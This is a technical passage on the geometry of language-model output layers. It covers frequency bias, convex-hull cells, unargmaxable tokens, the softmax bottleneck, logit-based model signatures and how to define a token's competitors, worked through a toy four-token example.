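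They then removed the offset and averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences. The average became flatter, with more probability on rare tokens. Its divergence from the actual token frequencies (zero for a perfect match) rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest model. In the two largest GPT-2 models it rose only to 0.17, so the offset matters much less there.

BERT's output bias has a separate number for each token, so it could have handled frequency instead. But removing that bias from the base model raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the offset raised it to 0.39. These removals show what a finished model depends on, but a model trained without an offset could learn to handle frequency elsewhere.

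One such place is W itself. Liu and colleagues looked for a single vector v for which softmax(Wv) matches the unigram distribution, each token's share of the training text. They fitted v by least squares, using the most frequent 70% of each model's vocabulary. The fit was good in all four model families and poor with random matrices. In the Pythia models, it improved about tenfold within the first few hundred training steps. The developers of most of the models have not released their training data, so the token counts came from one public text collection.

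Any hidden state splits into a multiple of v and a remainder perpendicular to v:

h = λv + h_rest

The first part adds about λ log p_i to token i's logit, plus a constant shared by all tokens, where p_i is the token's share of the training text. In effect, λ sets the strength of a frequency bias, which the model can adjust for each prediction. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text gave the model more clues. It stayed high when the experimenters shuffled the words. It was generally lower in larger models, and slightly negative in Llama-3.1-70B.

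Liu and colleagues argue that λ is comparable across models. But λ depends on which vectors count as perpendicular, and stretching the coordinates can change that without changing any probability. The remainder h_rest can also favour common tokens. The fall of λ within a single model is therefore better evidence than differences in λ between models.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces a similar effect to a few coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values. In most of the models it covers, common tokens have larger entries in the matching columns of W, so these coordinates raise those tokens' logits.

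The lengths of the unembedding vectors show no consistent relation to frequency:

- In GPT-2, tokens with a low w_i · β, which are mostly rare, tend to have longer vectors, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).
- In OLMo-1B, early in training, the lengths rise with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fall. This comes from *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026).
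- In Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found a correlation of just 0.03.

The input matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the computation, can follow a quite different pattern. In the same Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between a token's frequency and the length of its row in the input matrix. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite, with frequent tokens having shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. Findings about input vectors therefore cannot replace measurements of W.

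Even a consistent pattern would not show how large the cells are, because a cone's angle depends on the whole hull and the raw length of a row leaves out the gains. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues found that 478 of MiniCPM5-2B's reserved tokens have exactly the same output row, which length alone would not show. Without biases, these tokens have equal logits at every hidden state, so no wall separates them.

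### The ellipsoid as a signature

The output layer maps the ellipsoid of hidden states to an ellipsoid in the V-dimensional space of logits. The shape and position of the logit ellipsoid depend on W, the gains and the offset, so they differ from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues use this ellipsoid as a signature that can link a single prediction to the model that made it.

A checker needs the probabilities of all the tokens, W, the gains and the offset. The log probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which disappears when the checker subtracts the mean from each list. The checker then undoes the output layer, the offset and the gains, and tests whether the result has the length that normalization produces.

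The experiment used Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers first mapped each model's outputs into the output spaces of the others, using the tokens they share. The true source always had the smallest deviation, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final Olmo 2 model from the checkpoint saved just before it.

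A forger who does not know the weights would have to reconstruct the ellipsoid from outputs. The equation of an ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so a model with d = 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting the outputs would cost more than $16 million at 2025 prices, and that computing the ellipsoid from them would take thousands of years with their method. They have not ruled out a faster method.

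*The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* (Ganapavarapu, 2025) gives a looser description. It bounds the size of each layer's contribution and concludes that the logits lie inside a sum of ellipsoids. The contributions all lie in balls around the origin, and a sum of such balls is a larger ball, so the bound is really one solid ellipsoid. It also leaves out the final normalization, which would place the logits on the surface of an ellipsoid, a much smaller set.

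A fixed temperature rescales the ellipsoid and a nonlinear cap bends it, but neither changes the order of the tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) therefore use that order as a signature in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. In the toy model without biases, the six bisectors all pass through the origin and cut the plane into 12 wedges, each with its own ranking of the four tokens, so the model can produce only 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings. In a real model, that share is vanishingly small.

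They tested 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of them. They also prove that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The signature needs long lists, however. A ranking from Olmo 3 8B distinguished the model from its post-trained version only once the list reached 2,481 tokens.

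## Which tokens can win, and which pairs of cells touch

The toy model without biases has four tokens but only three cells, because D's vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. In any output layer without biases, a token can win exactly when its vector is a corner of the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, and two cells share a facet exactly when an edge of the hull joins their tokens' vectors.

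### Corners of the hull

A token wins at a hidden state if its logit is strictly higher than all the others. In a model without biases, all tokens tie at the origin, so none wins there. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls a token unargmaxable if it wins nowhere, which means its cell is empty.

Without biases, a token wins somewhere exactly when its vector is a corner of the hull, meaning it is not a weighted average of the other vectors.

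Suppose first that w_i is not a corner. Then there are weights λ_j, none of them negative and summing to 1, such that

w_i = Σ_{j≠i} λ_j w_j

Taking the dot product with any hidden state h gives ℓ_i = Σ λ_j ℓ_j, a weighted average of other tokens' scores. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high as token i.

Suppose w_i is a corner, so it lies outside the hull of the other vectors. Let q be the point of that hull nearest to w_i, and let h = w_i − q. No other vector extends beyond q in the direction of h, because a small step from q towards such a vector would reach a point of the hull closer to w_i. So w_j · h ≤ q · h for every other token j, while w_i · h = q · h + ‖h‖². Token i therefore wins at h by at least ‖h‖².

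In the toy model, the nearest point to w_B in the hull of A, C and D is w_D. This gives h = (−1, 1.5). At this h, B's logit is 3 and the runner-up, D, has a logit of −0.25. The margin of 3.25 equals ‖h‖².

If all the vectors are different and equally long, every token has a cell, because no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. If two tokens share a vector, neither can win.

Ma and Wolfinger state in Theorem 4.1 that the number of cells equals the vocabulary size, which is the number of sites. The number of non-empty cells can be smaller, as in the toy model, but the rest of the theorem still holds. They also define a concept as a token's cell, so D's concept would be the empty set.

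### The upper hull

With biases, we can add b_i to each unembedding vector as one more coordinate and 1 to the hidden state. The logit is then a plain dot product again:

ℓ_i = (w_i, b_i) · (h, 1)

The second vector always points upwards along the new axis, so only the upper side of the hull of the points (w_i, b_i) matters. Token i wins somewhere exactly when its point is a corner of this upper hull, meaning that no weighted average of the other points lies directly above it or coincides with it.

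In the toy model, only one set of weights produces D's vector from the other three:

w_D = 0.35 w_A + 0.45 w_B + 0.20 w_C

D therefore has a cell exactly when b_D is larger than 0.35 b_A + 0.45 b_B + 0.20 b_C. If the other biases are zero, any positive b_D is enough.

Biases cannot empty the cell of a token whose vector is a corner of the original hull, because far enough from the origin in some direction, that token's lead in dot product over every other token exceeds any fixed difference in biases. Over the set of all possible hidden states, biases can therefore add cells to the partition but cannot remove any that exist without them.

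### Testing one token

Computing the whole hull is impractical in a high-dimensional space, but a linear program can test a single token without it. A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. To test token t, Grivas and colleagues in effect solve this one:

maximize r
subject to (w_t − w_i) · h + b_t − b_i ≥ r ‖w_t − w_i‖ for every other token i,
and −100 ≤ h_k ≤ 100 for every coordinate k

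Dividing the left side of the first constraint by ‖w_t − w_i‖ gives the distance from h to the bisector of t and i, so r is the radius of the largest ball around h that crosses none of token t's bisectors. A positive r proves that the token has a cell, and the solver returns a hidden state where the token wins. If no positive r exists, the token cannot win within the allowed range. In the toy model, D has r ≈ 0.38 when b_D = 1. When b_D = 0, no positive r exists, and the weights 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 are enough to prove it.

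Grivas and colleagues found this program slow for more than about 1,000 tokens, so they ran a faster search first. For each token t, the search starts at h = w_t. If another token i has the highest logit, the search reflects h across the bisector of t and i, and repeats this until t wins or 2,500 steps have passed.

Suppose, for example, that B's vector were (2, 1). A wins at that point, with a logit of 8 against 5 for B. Reflecting the point across the bisector of A and B gives (−0.4, 2.2), where B wins with a logit of 1.4 against 0.7 for D. A failed search doesn't prove that a token has no cell, so the linear program is needed to determine whether it has one.

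### How probable can an interior token be?

In the toy model without biases, D's logit is the average of the other three with the weights above. Softmax turns an average of logits into a weighted geometric mean of probabilities:

p_D = p_A^0.35 × p_B^0.45 × p_C^0.20

This holds exactly at every hidden state, because the weights sum to 1 and the softmax denominator therefore appears once on both sides.

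The formula limits how large p_D can be. A, B and C share the remaining probability, 1 − p_D. Their weighted geometric mean is largest when they share it in proportion to the weights, which gives

p_D ≤ 1 / (1 + e^H), with H = −Σ λ_j ln λ_j

H is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For D, H is about 1.05, so p_D never exceeds 0.26. It reaches this maximum near h = (0.03, 0.19), where B is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.33.

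In a model without biases, the same formula applies to any token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. If the vector is almost a copy of one other token's, the limit on the token's probability is close to one half. If it is an equally weighted average of m other vectors, the limit is 1/(m + 1). Changing the temperature does not raise this limit, because the token's logit is still the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits.

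D can still be the runner-up. At (1, 0), the logits are 4 for A, 1 for D, 0 for B and −2 for C. D also comes second to B at (0, 1) and to C at (−0.5, −1). It is the runner-up in exactly half of all directions, because replacing h with −h reverses the ranking. A token that never comes first therefore never comes last, so D is always second or third, and the reversal swaps those two positions.

### Searches in real models

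Researchers first looked for such tokens in small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that for any hidden state, some word on the hull is at least as probable as any interior word. They called this the stolen probability effect. They then trained two kinds of model on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The AWD-LSTM has a single softmax, while the mixture of softmaxes (MoS) averages several softmax distributions computed from different hidden states.

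The standard program for finding hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate detector to classify words as interior. They recorded the highest probability each word received anywhere in the training text. The table gives the average of these maximums for the top 500 words of each group, with a trigram model, which predicts a word from counts of three-word sequences, for comparison.

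| Model | d | Words classified as interior | Interior words | Other words | Interior words, trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 22.6% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% | 30.9% |

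The trigram model gave much higher probabilities to the interior words than the neural models did, except in the last row. Demeter and colleagues mixed trigram predictions into the MoS model with d = 100 in contexts likely to precede an interior word. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on interior words in the test text, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall.

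The counts of interior words are less reliable than the differences in probability. Demeter and colleagues set the detector's sensitivity to the lowest value that would classify at least 1,000 words as interior, so it would have classified words as interior even if none were. In a check in ten dimensions, nearly all the words it classified as interior were, but that does not show how accurate it is in 50 to 200 dimensions.

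The last row of the table looks doubtful for another reason. The limit on an interior word's probability still holds when several softmaxes are averaged, because a weighted geometric mean is concave. Ignoring biases, a word can reach a probability of 40% only if more than 85% of its weight λ falls on a single other word. This seems unlikely for hundreds of words, so the detector probably misclassified many of them.

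A large enough bias can free an interior word from the limit, as D shows, although Demeter and colleagues also argued that biases cannot. The biases in their MoS model with d = 100 were small, averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the others.

Two years later, Grivas and colleagues applied their exact method to 150 published models. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had an unargmaxable token, and the fast search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from a group of 32 Helsinki-NLP models with d = 512. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and tokenizer artifacts, and only two were recognizable word stems. Grivas and colleagues did not expect them to affect translation quality.

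Rare tokens were the hardest to verify. The number of tokens that needed the linear program also depended on the random starting weights. It was 8, 3 and 366 in three models that differed only in those weights.

These tests show only that a cell exists somewhere in a large box of hidden states. In a model with biases or a LayerNorm offset, the final normalization could still prevent the model from producing any hidden state in that cell.

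*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and again found no unargmaxable words. Nobody seems to have published such a search for a model from 2025 or 2026. None of the 478 reserved tokens that share one output row in MiniCPM5-2B can win, but they are a special case. For ordinary tokens in current models, the best available guide is the geometry of random vectors, which suggests that empty cells should be rare.

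### The softmax bottleneck

Empty cells are possible because of the softmax bottleneck, which Zhilin Yang and colleagues named in 2018. Their argument, which *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates, concerns the whole table of a model's predictions.

The logits for N different contexts form an N × V table with one row per context. This table is the product of an N × d matrix of hidden states and the d × V transpose of W, so its rank, the largest number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Log probabilities differ from logits only by a constant in each row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If the table of the language's true log probabilities has rank greater than d + 1, no choice of hidden states and W can reproduce it exactly.

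Every token can have a non-empty cell even when the rank is low. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the correct top token a probability as close as we like to its true value, however large the vocabulary. Any token can win, for example, if the tokens' vectors lie on the parabola (t, t²), with a different t for each token. Each vector is then a corner of the hull. At h = (2a, −1), the logit of the token at t is 2at − t² = a² − (t − a)², so the token at t = a wins.

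Training may not find such an arrangement. Godey and Artzi trained a model on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. With d = 576, the model learned the language easily when the vocabulary had about a thousand symbols. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared around 300 times in the data.

They trace the failure to the training signal. For each prediction, training computes a desired change for all V logits, but W compresses it to d numbers before it reaches the earlier layers. In five families of trained models, the lost part had 95–99% of the signal's length. The surviving part still had about 14–31%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem. A random matrix with d = 4,096 and V = 128,000 would keep about 18%, so trained matrices seem to do roughly as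 well as random ones.

Godey and Artzi also trained eight models with the same transformer layers but limited the rank of W to values from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. A low rank both restricts the possible distributions and compresses the training signal. This comparison cannot separate the two effects, but the experiment with the artificial language can, because two dimensions would have been enough to represent that language.

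### Possible rankings and top-k sets

The bottleneck also limits which rankings of the tokens the model can produce. Grivas and colleagues picture this in the V-dimensional space of logits. The hyperplanes on which two logits are equal cut that space into V! regions, one for each ranking. The output layer can reach only a flat d-dimensional slice of the space, and a ranking is possible only if the slice passes through its region. Except for special arrangements of the vectors, the number of possible rankings depends only on V, d and whether the layer has biases. The values of W determine which rankings are possible.

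With three tokens in a plane, all six rankings are possible. The toy model can produce only 12 rankings, which are all the ones that place D second or third.

We can estimate the number of rankings for a realistic model from a standard bound, which *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) uses in a proof. When m is at least d, m hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most (2em/d)^d regions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 8.2 billion pairs, each with its own bisecting hyperplane. With d = 4,096, the bound is about 10^29,000 rankings, out of roughly 10^598,000 conceivable ones.

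Most uses of a language model depend only on the first few places of the ranking, where the limit is much looser. Zucchet and colleagues ask when a model can split nearly all the probability equally among any chosen set of k tokens. This requires a hidden state at which exactly those k tokens tie for first place. They prove that some W allows this for every set of k tokens if d is at least 2k, and that no W does if d is smaller, as long as the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more than d.

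The lower limit comes from Radon's theorem, which says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A point in the overlap is a weighted average of each group's points, so no hidden state can score every token in one group above every token in the other. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 tokens. For d = 4,096 and a large vocabulary, some set of 2,049 tokens can therefore never be the top 2,049, whatever the values of W.

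Top-k sampling rarely uses close to 2,000 tokens. But the arrangement that achieves the limit of d/2 separates the chosen tokens from the others by tiny margins, so small errors in the hidden state would change which tokens score highest. Zucchet and colleagues show that random vectors tolerate such errors if d is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of V/k.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained small transformers on artificial text with known next-word probabilities. Increasing d mainly improved predictions in contexts with many plausible next words and barely changed predictions in contexts with only one.

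### Edges and touching cells

Two cells share a facet where their tokens tie for the highest logit. Without biases, this means that for some h, w_i · h = w_j · h and every other dot product is smaller. The segment between w_i and w_j is then the part of the hull furthest in the direction of h, which is the condition for it to be an edge. So two cells share a facet exactly when an edge of the hull joins their vectors. With biases, the same is true of the upper hull of the points (w_i, b_i).

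In two dimensions without biases, the hull is a polygon and each corner has two edges, so each cell has exactly two neighbours, however many tokens have cells. In three dimensions the number of neighbours can vary, but a polyhedron with n corners has at most 3n − 6 edges, so a cell has fewer than six neighbours on average.

Four dimensions are enough to remove this limit completely. Give each token a different number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For any two tokens, at t = a and t = b, we can choose h so that the logits are

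ℓ(t) = constant − (t − a)² (t − b)²

because the right-hand side is a polynomial of degree four, and the entries of h can supply all its coefficients except the constant. The two chosen tokens tie, and every other token scores lower. For the tokens at t = 1 and t = 2, the hidden state is (12, −13, 6, −1). Both have a logit of 4, while the token at t = 3 has a logit of 0 and the one at t = 4 has −32. Every pair of cells touches, however many tokens there are.

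Geometers call a hull 2-neighbourly if every pair of its corners is joined by an edge, and k-neighbourly if every set of up to k corners forms a face. A tetrahedron is 2-neighbourly, but a cube is not, because the line between opposite corners passes through its interior.

### Random vectors in thousands of dimensions

The four-dimensional example needs a special arrangement, but in thousands of dimensions random vectors behave the same way. Suppose the entries of every unembedding vector are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with d = 4,096 and V = 128,000. At h = w_i, token i has a logit of about d = 4,096. The other logits have a standard deviation of about √d = 64, and the largest is around √(2d ln V) = 310. Token i wins easily, so it has a cell and its vector is a corner. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) makes a similar observation about random vectors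 and power-diagram cells in attention.

At h = w_i + w_j, tokens i and j both have logits near 4,096, and the largest of the other logits is around 440. A slight change to h makes the two logits equal without bringing any other logit near them, so the two cells touch.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, proved a much stronger result about all such pairs and larger groups at once. With overwhelming probability for large d, every set of up to about

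d / (2e ln(V/d))

random normal vectors forms a face of the hull. For d = 4,096 and V = 128,000 this is about 219. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768 and V = 50,257, it is about 34. Touching cells require only sets of two, so for random vectors of these sizes we should expect practically every cell to touch every other one. The formula describes a limit for large d and is only a rough guide at a particular size, but both numbers are far above two.

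In a fixed low dimension, by contrast, Donoho and Tanner note that adding more random points leaves nearly all of them inside the hull, and the number of corners grows only like a power of ln V. The dimension doesn't have to be very high to avoid this, though. Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens in a random output layer with 10,000 tokens once d is above about 30.

All these numbers are for random vectors, and trained matrices are not random. However, applying an invertible stretch to the space or adding the same vector to every row of W does not change which pairs form edges, so Donoho and Tanner's result also covers vectors that share a common mean or vary more in some directions than in others.

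Very short vectors, near copies and tight clusters could affect which tokens can win. For the sizes above, though, a token with a random direction would still win at its own vector unless that vector were shorter than about a thirteenth of the typical length.

No published study appears to have counted the edges in the hull of a real unembedding matrix. Testing all 8.2 billion pairs would take a lot of compute, but a random sample would give a good estimate. To test a pair, one could run the linear program with the extra condition that the two logits are equal.

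Even if nearly every pair of cells touched, this would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. Ma and Wolfinger cite a similar warning by Golechha and colleagues (2025), who found that the polytope structures attributed to concepts also arise in high-dimensional spaces for random, meaningless sets of concepts.

A list of touching cells is therefore a poor guide to which tokens compete. If a token's cell touches almost every other cell, the list includes most of the vocabulary. The list can also omit a competitor. For example, at h = (1, 0), D is the runner-up to A but isn't on the list because it has no cell.

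## What a boundary means and which tokens compete at a hidden state

At a given hidden state, the top token can have three different main competitors, depending on whether tokens are compared by logit, distance or probability. All three comparisons start with the bisector of two tokens.

### Log-odds across a bisector

Under softmax, p_i / p_j equals exp(ℓ_i − ℓ_j). Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of token i against token j:

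log(p_i / p_j) = ℓ_i − ℓ_j = (w_i − w_j) · h + b_i − b_j

On the bisector, the log-odds are zero and the two tokens are equally probable. The vector w_i − w_j is perpendicular to the bisector and points towards token i's side. Moving h parallel to the bisector leaves the log-odds unchanged. Moving it a distance t in the direction of w_i − w_j raises them by t‖w_i − w_j‖, wherever h starts.

Dividing the logit difference by this rate gives the distance from h to the bisector:

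distance = |ℓ_i − ℓ_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖

In the toy model without biases, the hidden state h = (1, −0.2) gives A a logit of 4 and C a logit of −1.6, a difference of 5.6. The normal w_A − w_C = (6, 2) has a length of about 6.32, so h is 5.6 / 6.32 ≈ 0.89 from the bisector of A and C.

The length of the normal also determines how sharp the transition is. Token i's share of the combined probability of tokens i and j is 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_i − ℓ_j))). This share rises from 10% to 90% as ℓ_i − ℓ_j goes from −2.2 to 2.2, over a distance of about 4.4/‖w_i − w_j‖ along the normal. That distance is 0.69 for A and C but 1.44 for A and D, whose vectors are closer together.

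### Bisector and facet

A bisector depends only on the two tokens it separates. At (−1, 3), A and C both have a logit of −4, so the point lies on their bisector. But B's logit there is 6, so A and C each have a probability of only about 0.005%. Crossing the bisector at this point changes which of A and C is more likely, but B remains the top token.

The facet is the part of the bisector where crossing changes the top token. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) calls this part the effective decision boundary and treats the rest of the hyperplane as inactive. Mabrok's *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* likewise defines the boundary between two regions as the set of points on the bisecting hyperplane where both tokens tie for the highest logit.

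In the picture of tilted sheets, the whole line where two sheets cross projects down to the bisector, a result that Ma and Wolfinger take from Aurenhammer. Only the part of that line that no third sheet covers projects to the facet.

### Ties among several tokens

Three tokens tie where their bisectors meet. In a space of d dimensions, two tokens tie on a flat set of dimension d − 1, and each further token usually lowers the dimension by one, so k tokens usually tie on a flat set of dimension d − k + 1. In a plane, a three-way tie is therefore usually a single point. With b_D = 1 in the toy model, A, B and D tie at (0.5, 1), where each has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.33. When k tokens tie for first place, each has a probability of at most 1/k.

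Near-ties among several tokens occur in real text. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing models' outputs token by token, gives an example from a Gemini model. The five most likely tokens were "the" (15.11%), "through" (13.91%), "in" (12.80%), and "concerning" and "themes" (11.76% each). If these are probabilities at a temperature of 1, all five logits lie within about 0.25 of each other. The model output a token with a probability of 11.76%, lower than three of the alternatives.

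LLMbench reports an entropy of 2.315 bits for this position, which is the entropy of the five probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. This leaves out all other tokens, which together have 35% of the probability. None of them can be more likely than the fifth-ranked token, so the entropy of the full distribution is at least about 3 bits.

### Three meanings of "competitor"

At h = (1, −0.2), the toy model gives these values:

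| Token | Logit | Probability | Gap to A's logit | Distance to the bisector with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.942 | – | – |
| D | 0.9 | 0.042 | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.012 | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| C | −1.6 | 0.003 | 5.6 | 0.89 |

The last column reverses the order of the logits. D is the runner-up and has the most distant bisector, while C has the lowest logit and the nearest bisector.

The most common definition ranks tokens by logit and counts the runner-up, or a longer list of high-ranking tokens, as the top token's competitors. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the competitor set as the next K tokens after the top one. Ranking by logit identifies the most likely alternatives for a sampler, but not what the model would output if h moved slightly, because the runner-up may have no cell, as D shows.

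A second definition picks the token whose cell is nearest. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for finding the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer, uses it for linear classifiers. If t is the top token, the distance from h to the edge of its cell is

min over j ≠ t of (ℓ_t − ℓ_j) / ‖w_t − w_j‖

and the token j that gives the minimum is the one on the other side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) likewise takes the minimum over all competing classes.

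In the toy model, the smallest distance from h to a bisector is 0.89, for the A–C bisector. The nearest point on that bisector is h − 0.14(6, 2) = (0.16, −0.48), where 0.14 is the logit difference divided by the squared length of the normal, 5.6/40. A and C both have a logit of 0.64 there, compared with −0.08 for D and −0.96 for B, so the point lies on the facet between A and C, and C's cell is 0.89 from h.

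The bisector nearest to h always passes this test. Suppose a ball centered at h is just large enough to touch that bisector. None of the top token's bisectors pass through the ball's interior, so the whole ball lies in the top token's cell, and the point where it touches the nearest bisector lies on the edge of that cell.

A more distant bisector can fail the test, as the A–D bisector does. Its nearest point to h is about (−0.005, −0.032), where C has the highest logit, so a straight path from h enters C's cell just before reaching that point. The A–B bisector passes because its nearest point to h, (0.12, 0.24), lies on the facet between A and B. B's cell is therefore 0.98 away from h.

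Scott conflates the first two definitions. He divides the margin by ‖w_t − w_v‖, where v is the runner-up, and correctly proves that this is the distance to the hyperplane where t and v tie. But he calls the whole hyperplane a facet, and a figure caption describes the result as the distance to the nearest facet. At h = (1, −0.2), the formula gives 1.02, which is the distance to a hyperplane that contains no facet. In general, the distance to the runner-up's hyperplane is an upper bound on the distance to the edge of the cell.

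The third definition covers all the tokens that share the probability. This group can contain one token or hundreds, and it needs a probability threshold to set its limit. In LLMbench's example from a second model, "and" had 49.27%, the full stop 37.19% and "as" 8.17%, so two tokens held about 86% of the probability. In the Gemini example, even five tokens held only about two thirds.

The tokens that compete at a hidden state are not necessarily similar in meaning. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) starts from a model's 100 most likely next tokens, removes those that are not whole words, and has an instruction-following model pick the ones that could replace a given word in its context. This last step is necessary because a likely next token can differ in meaning from the top one.

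*Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the tokens a transformer most often confuses with a given one. The top eight for "may" are months or "can", and ten of the top twelve for "north" are directions. For "15th", the top seven are small ordinal numbers. Most of these belong to the same category as the original word but would change the sentence's meaning. The examples are few, and each list combines many occurrences of a word, so it does not show the runner-up at any single hidden state. There seems to be no systematic study of what runner-up tokens mean in current models.

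### Near-synonyms

Two tokens with similar unembedding vectors have similar logits at every hidden state, apart from any difference in their biases. Scott shows that pushing the hidden state towards one of the vectors separates the two logits only slightly. If the vectors w_i and w_j have length 1 and cosine similarity ρ, then ‖w_i − w_j‖ = √(2(1 − ρ)), and adding 3w_i to the hidden state raises the log-odds of i against j by 3(1 − ρ). The increase is 3 for perpendicular vectors but only 0.15 for ρ = 0.95, because token j's logit rises by almost as much as token i's.

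It may seem that their bisector must then be close to h. But the distance formula divides the small gap between the logits by the small length of w_i − w_j. In a model without biases, it simplifies to

distance = ‖h‖ |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between h and w_i − w_j. The length of the difference cancels, so only its direction matters.

Suppose the toy model has a fifth token, E, with the vector (3.9, 0.06), close to A's (4, 0). E lies just outside the hull of the original four vectors and has a narrow cell between those of A and B. At h = (1, −0.2), E's logit is 3.888, only 0.112 below A's. The difference w_A − w_E = (0.1, −0.06) has a length of about 0.117, so h is 0.96 from the bisector between A and E, while C's cell is 0.89 away.

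A's probability falls from 94% to 51%, while E has 46% and C has 0.2%. A sampler at T = 1 would output E almost as often as A, even though h would have to move at least 0.96 to put E first. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities also changes slowly as h moves away from the A–E bisector. Starting on the bisector, h would have to move about 19 units along the normal to make A nine times as probable as E.

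The bisector between near-synonyms can also be close to h if the difference between their vectors is almost perpendicular to h. With w_E = (3.9, 0.3), h is only 0.51 from the bisector. The similarity of two vectors is therefore a poor guide to how far h is from the boundary between them.

### Spheres and stretched coordinates

The final normalization prevents h from moving freely in every direction. Suppose the hidden states have to stay on a sphere around the origin and the model has no biases. All bisectors then pass through the centre of the sphere. The angle θ through which h must turn to reach a bisector satisfies

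sin θ = distance / ‖h‖

In the toy model, h has to turn by 60° to reach C's cell and by 75° to reach B's. The distances along the circle through h are 1.07 and 1.33, compared with straight-line distances of 0.89 and 0.98. A larger straight-line distance always means a larger angle here, so both measures put the bisectors in the same order.

An offset in the final normalization can break this rule, because it moves the centre of the sphere away from the point where the bisectors meet. The order can then change, and some bisectors may not intersect the sphere. With LayerNorm, the distance formula for the normalized vector n must use the folded vectors g ⊙ w_i, each with the mean of its entries subtracted.

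Rescaling the coordinates is a bigger problem for the nearest-cell definition. Multiplying the first hidden coordinate by 4 and dividing the first coordinate of each unembedding vector by 4 moves the state to (4, −0.2) without changing the logits. But the state's distances to A's bisectors with B, C and D are now 1.97, 2.24 and 3.44, so B's cell is now the nearest.

A claim about which cell is nearest must therefore specify its coordinates. One reasonable choice is the space of the normalized vector n, before the gains are applied, with g ⊙ w_i as the unembedding vectors. In these coordinates, multiplying a gain by 4 and dividing the matching column of W by 4 changes nothing.

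### Attributing a logit difference to parts of the model

A transformer adds up the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each logit difference is linear in h. Researchers can therefore split the difference into one contribution per component. Let x be the vector before the final normalization and u_c the output of component c, so that x is the sum of all the u_c. With RMSNorm,

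ℓ_i − ℓ_j = Σ_c (w_i − w_j) · (g ⊙ u_c) / rms(x) + b_i − b_j

where rms(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x. A positive term is a push towards token i and a negative term a push towards token j. With LayerNorm, one also subtracts the mean of the entries from each u_c and adds a term for the offset. This method is direct logit attribution, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits it to Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2022).

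For example, suppose that two components contribute (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1.2) to h = (1, −0.2), after normalization. The contributions to A's lead over each of the other tokens are:

| Comparison | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| A against C | 11 | −5.4 | 5.6 |
| A against D | 4 | −0.9 | 3.1 |

The second component favours A slightly over B, but it favours C and D over A. So whether it "supports" A depends on which competitor the researcher compares A with.

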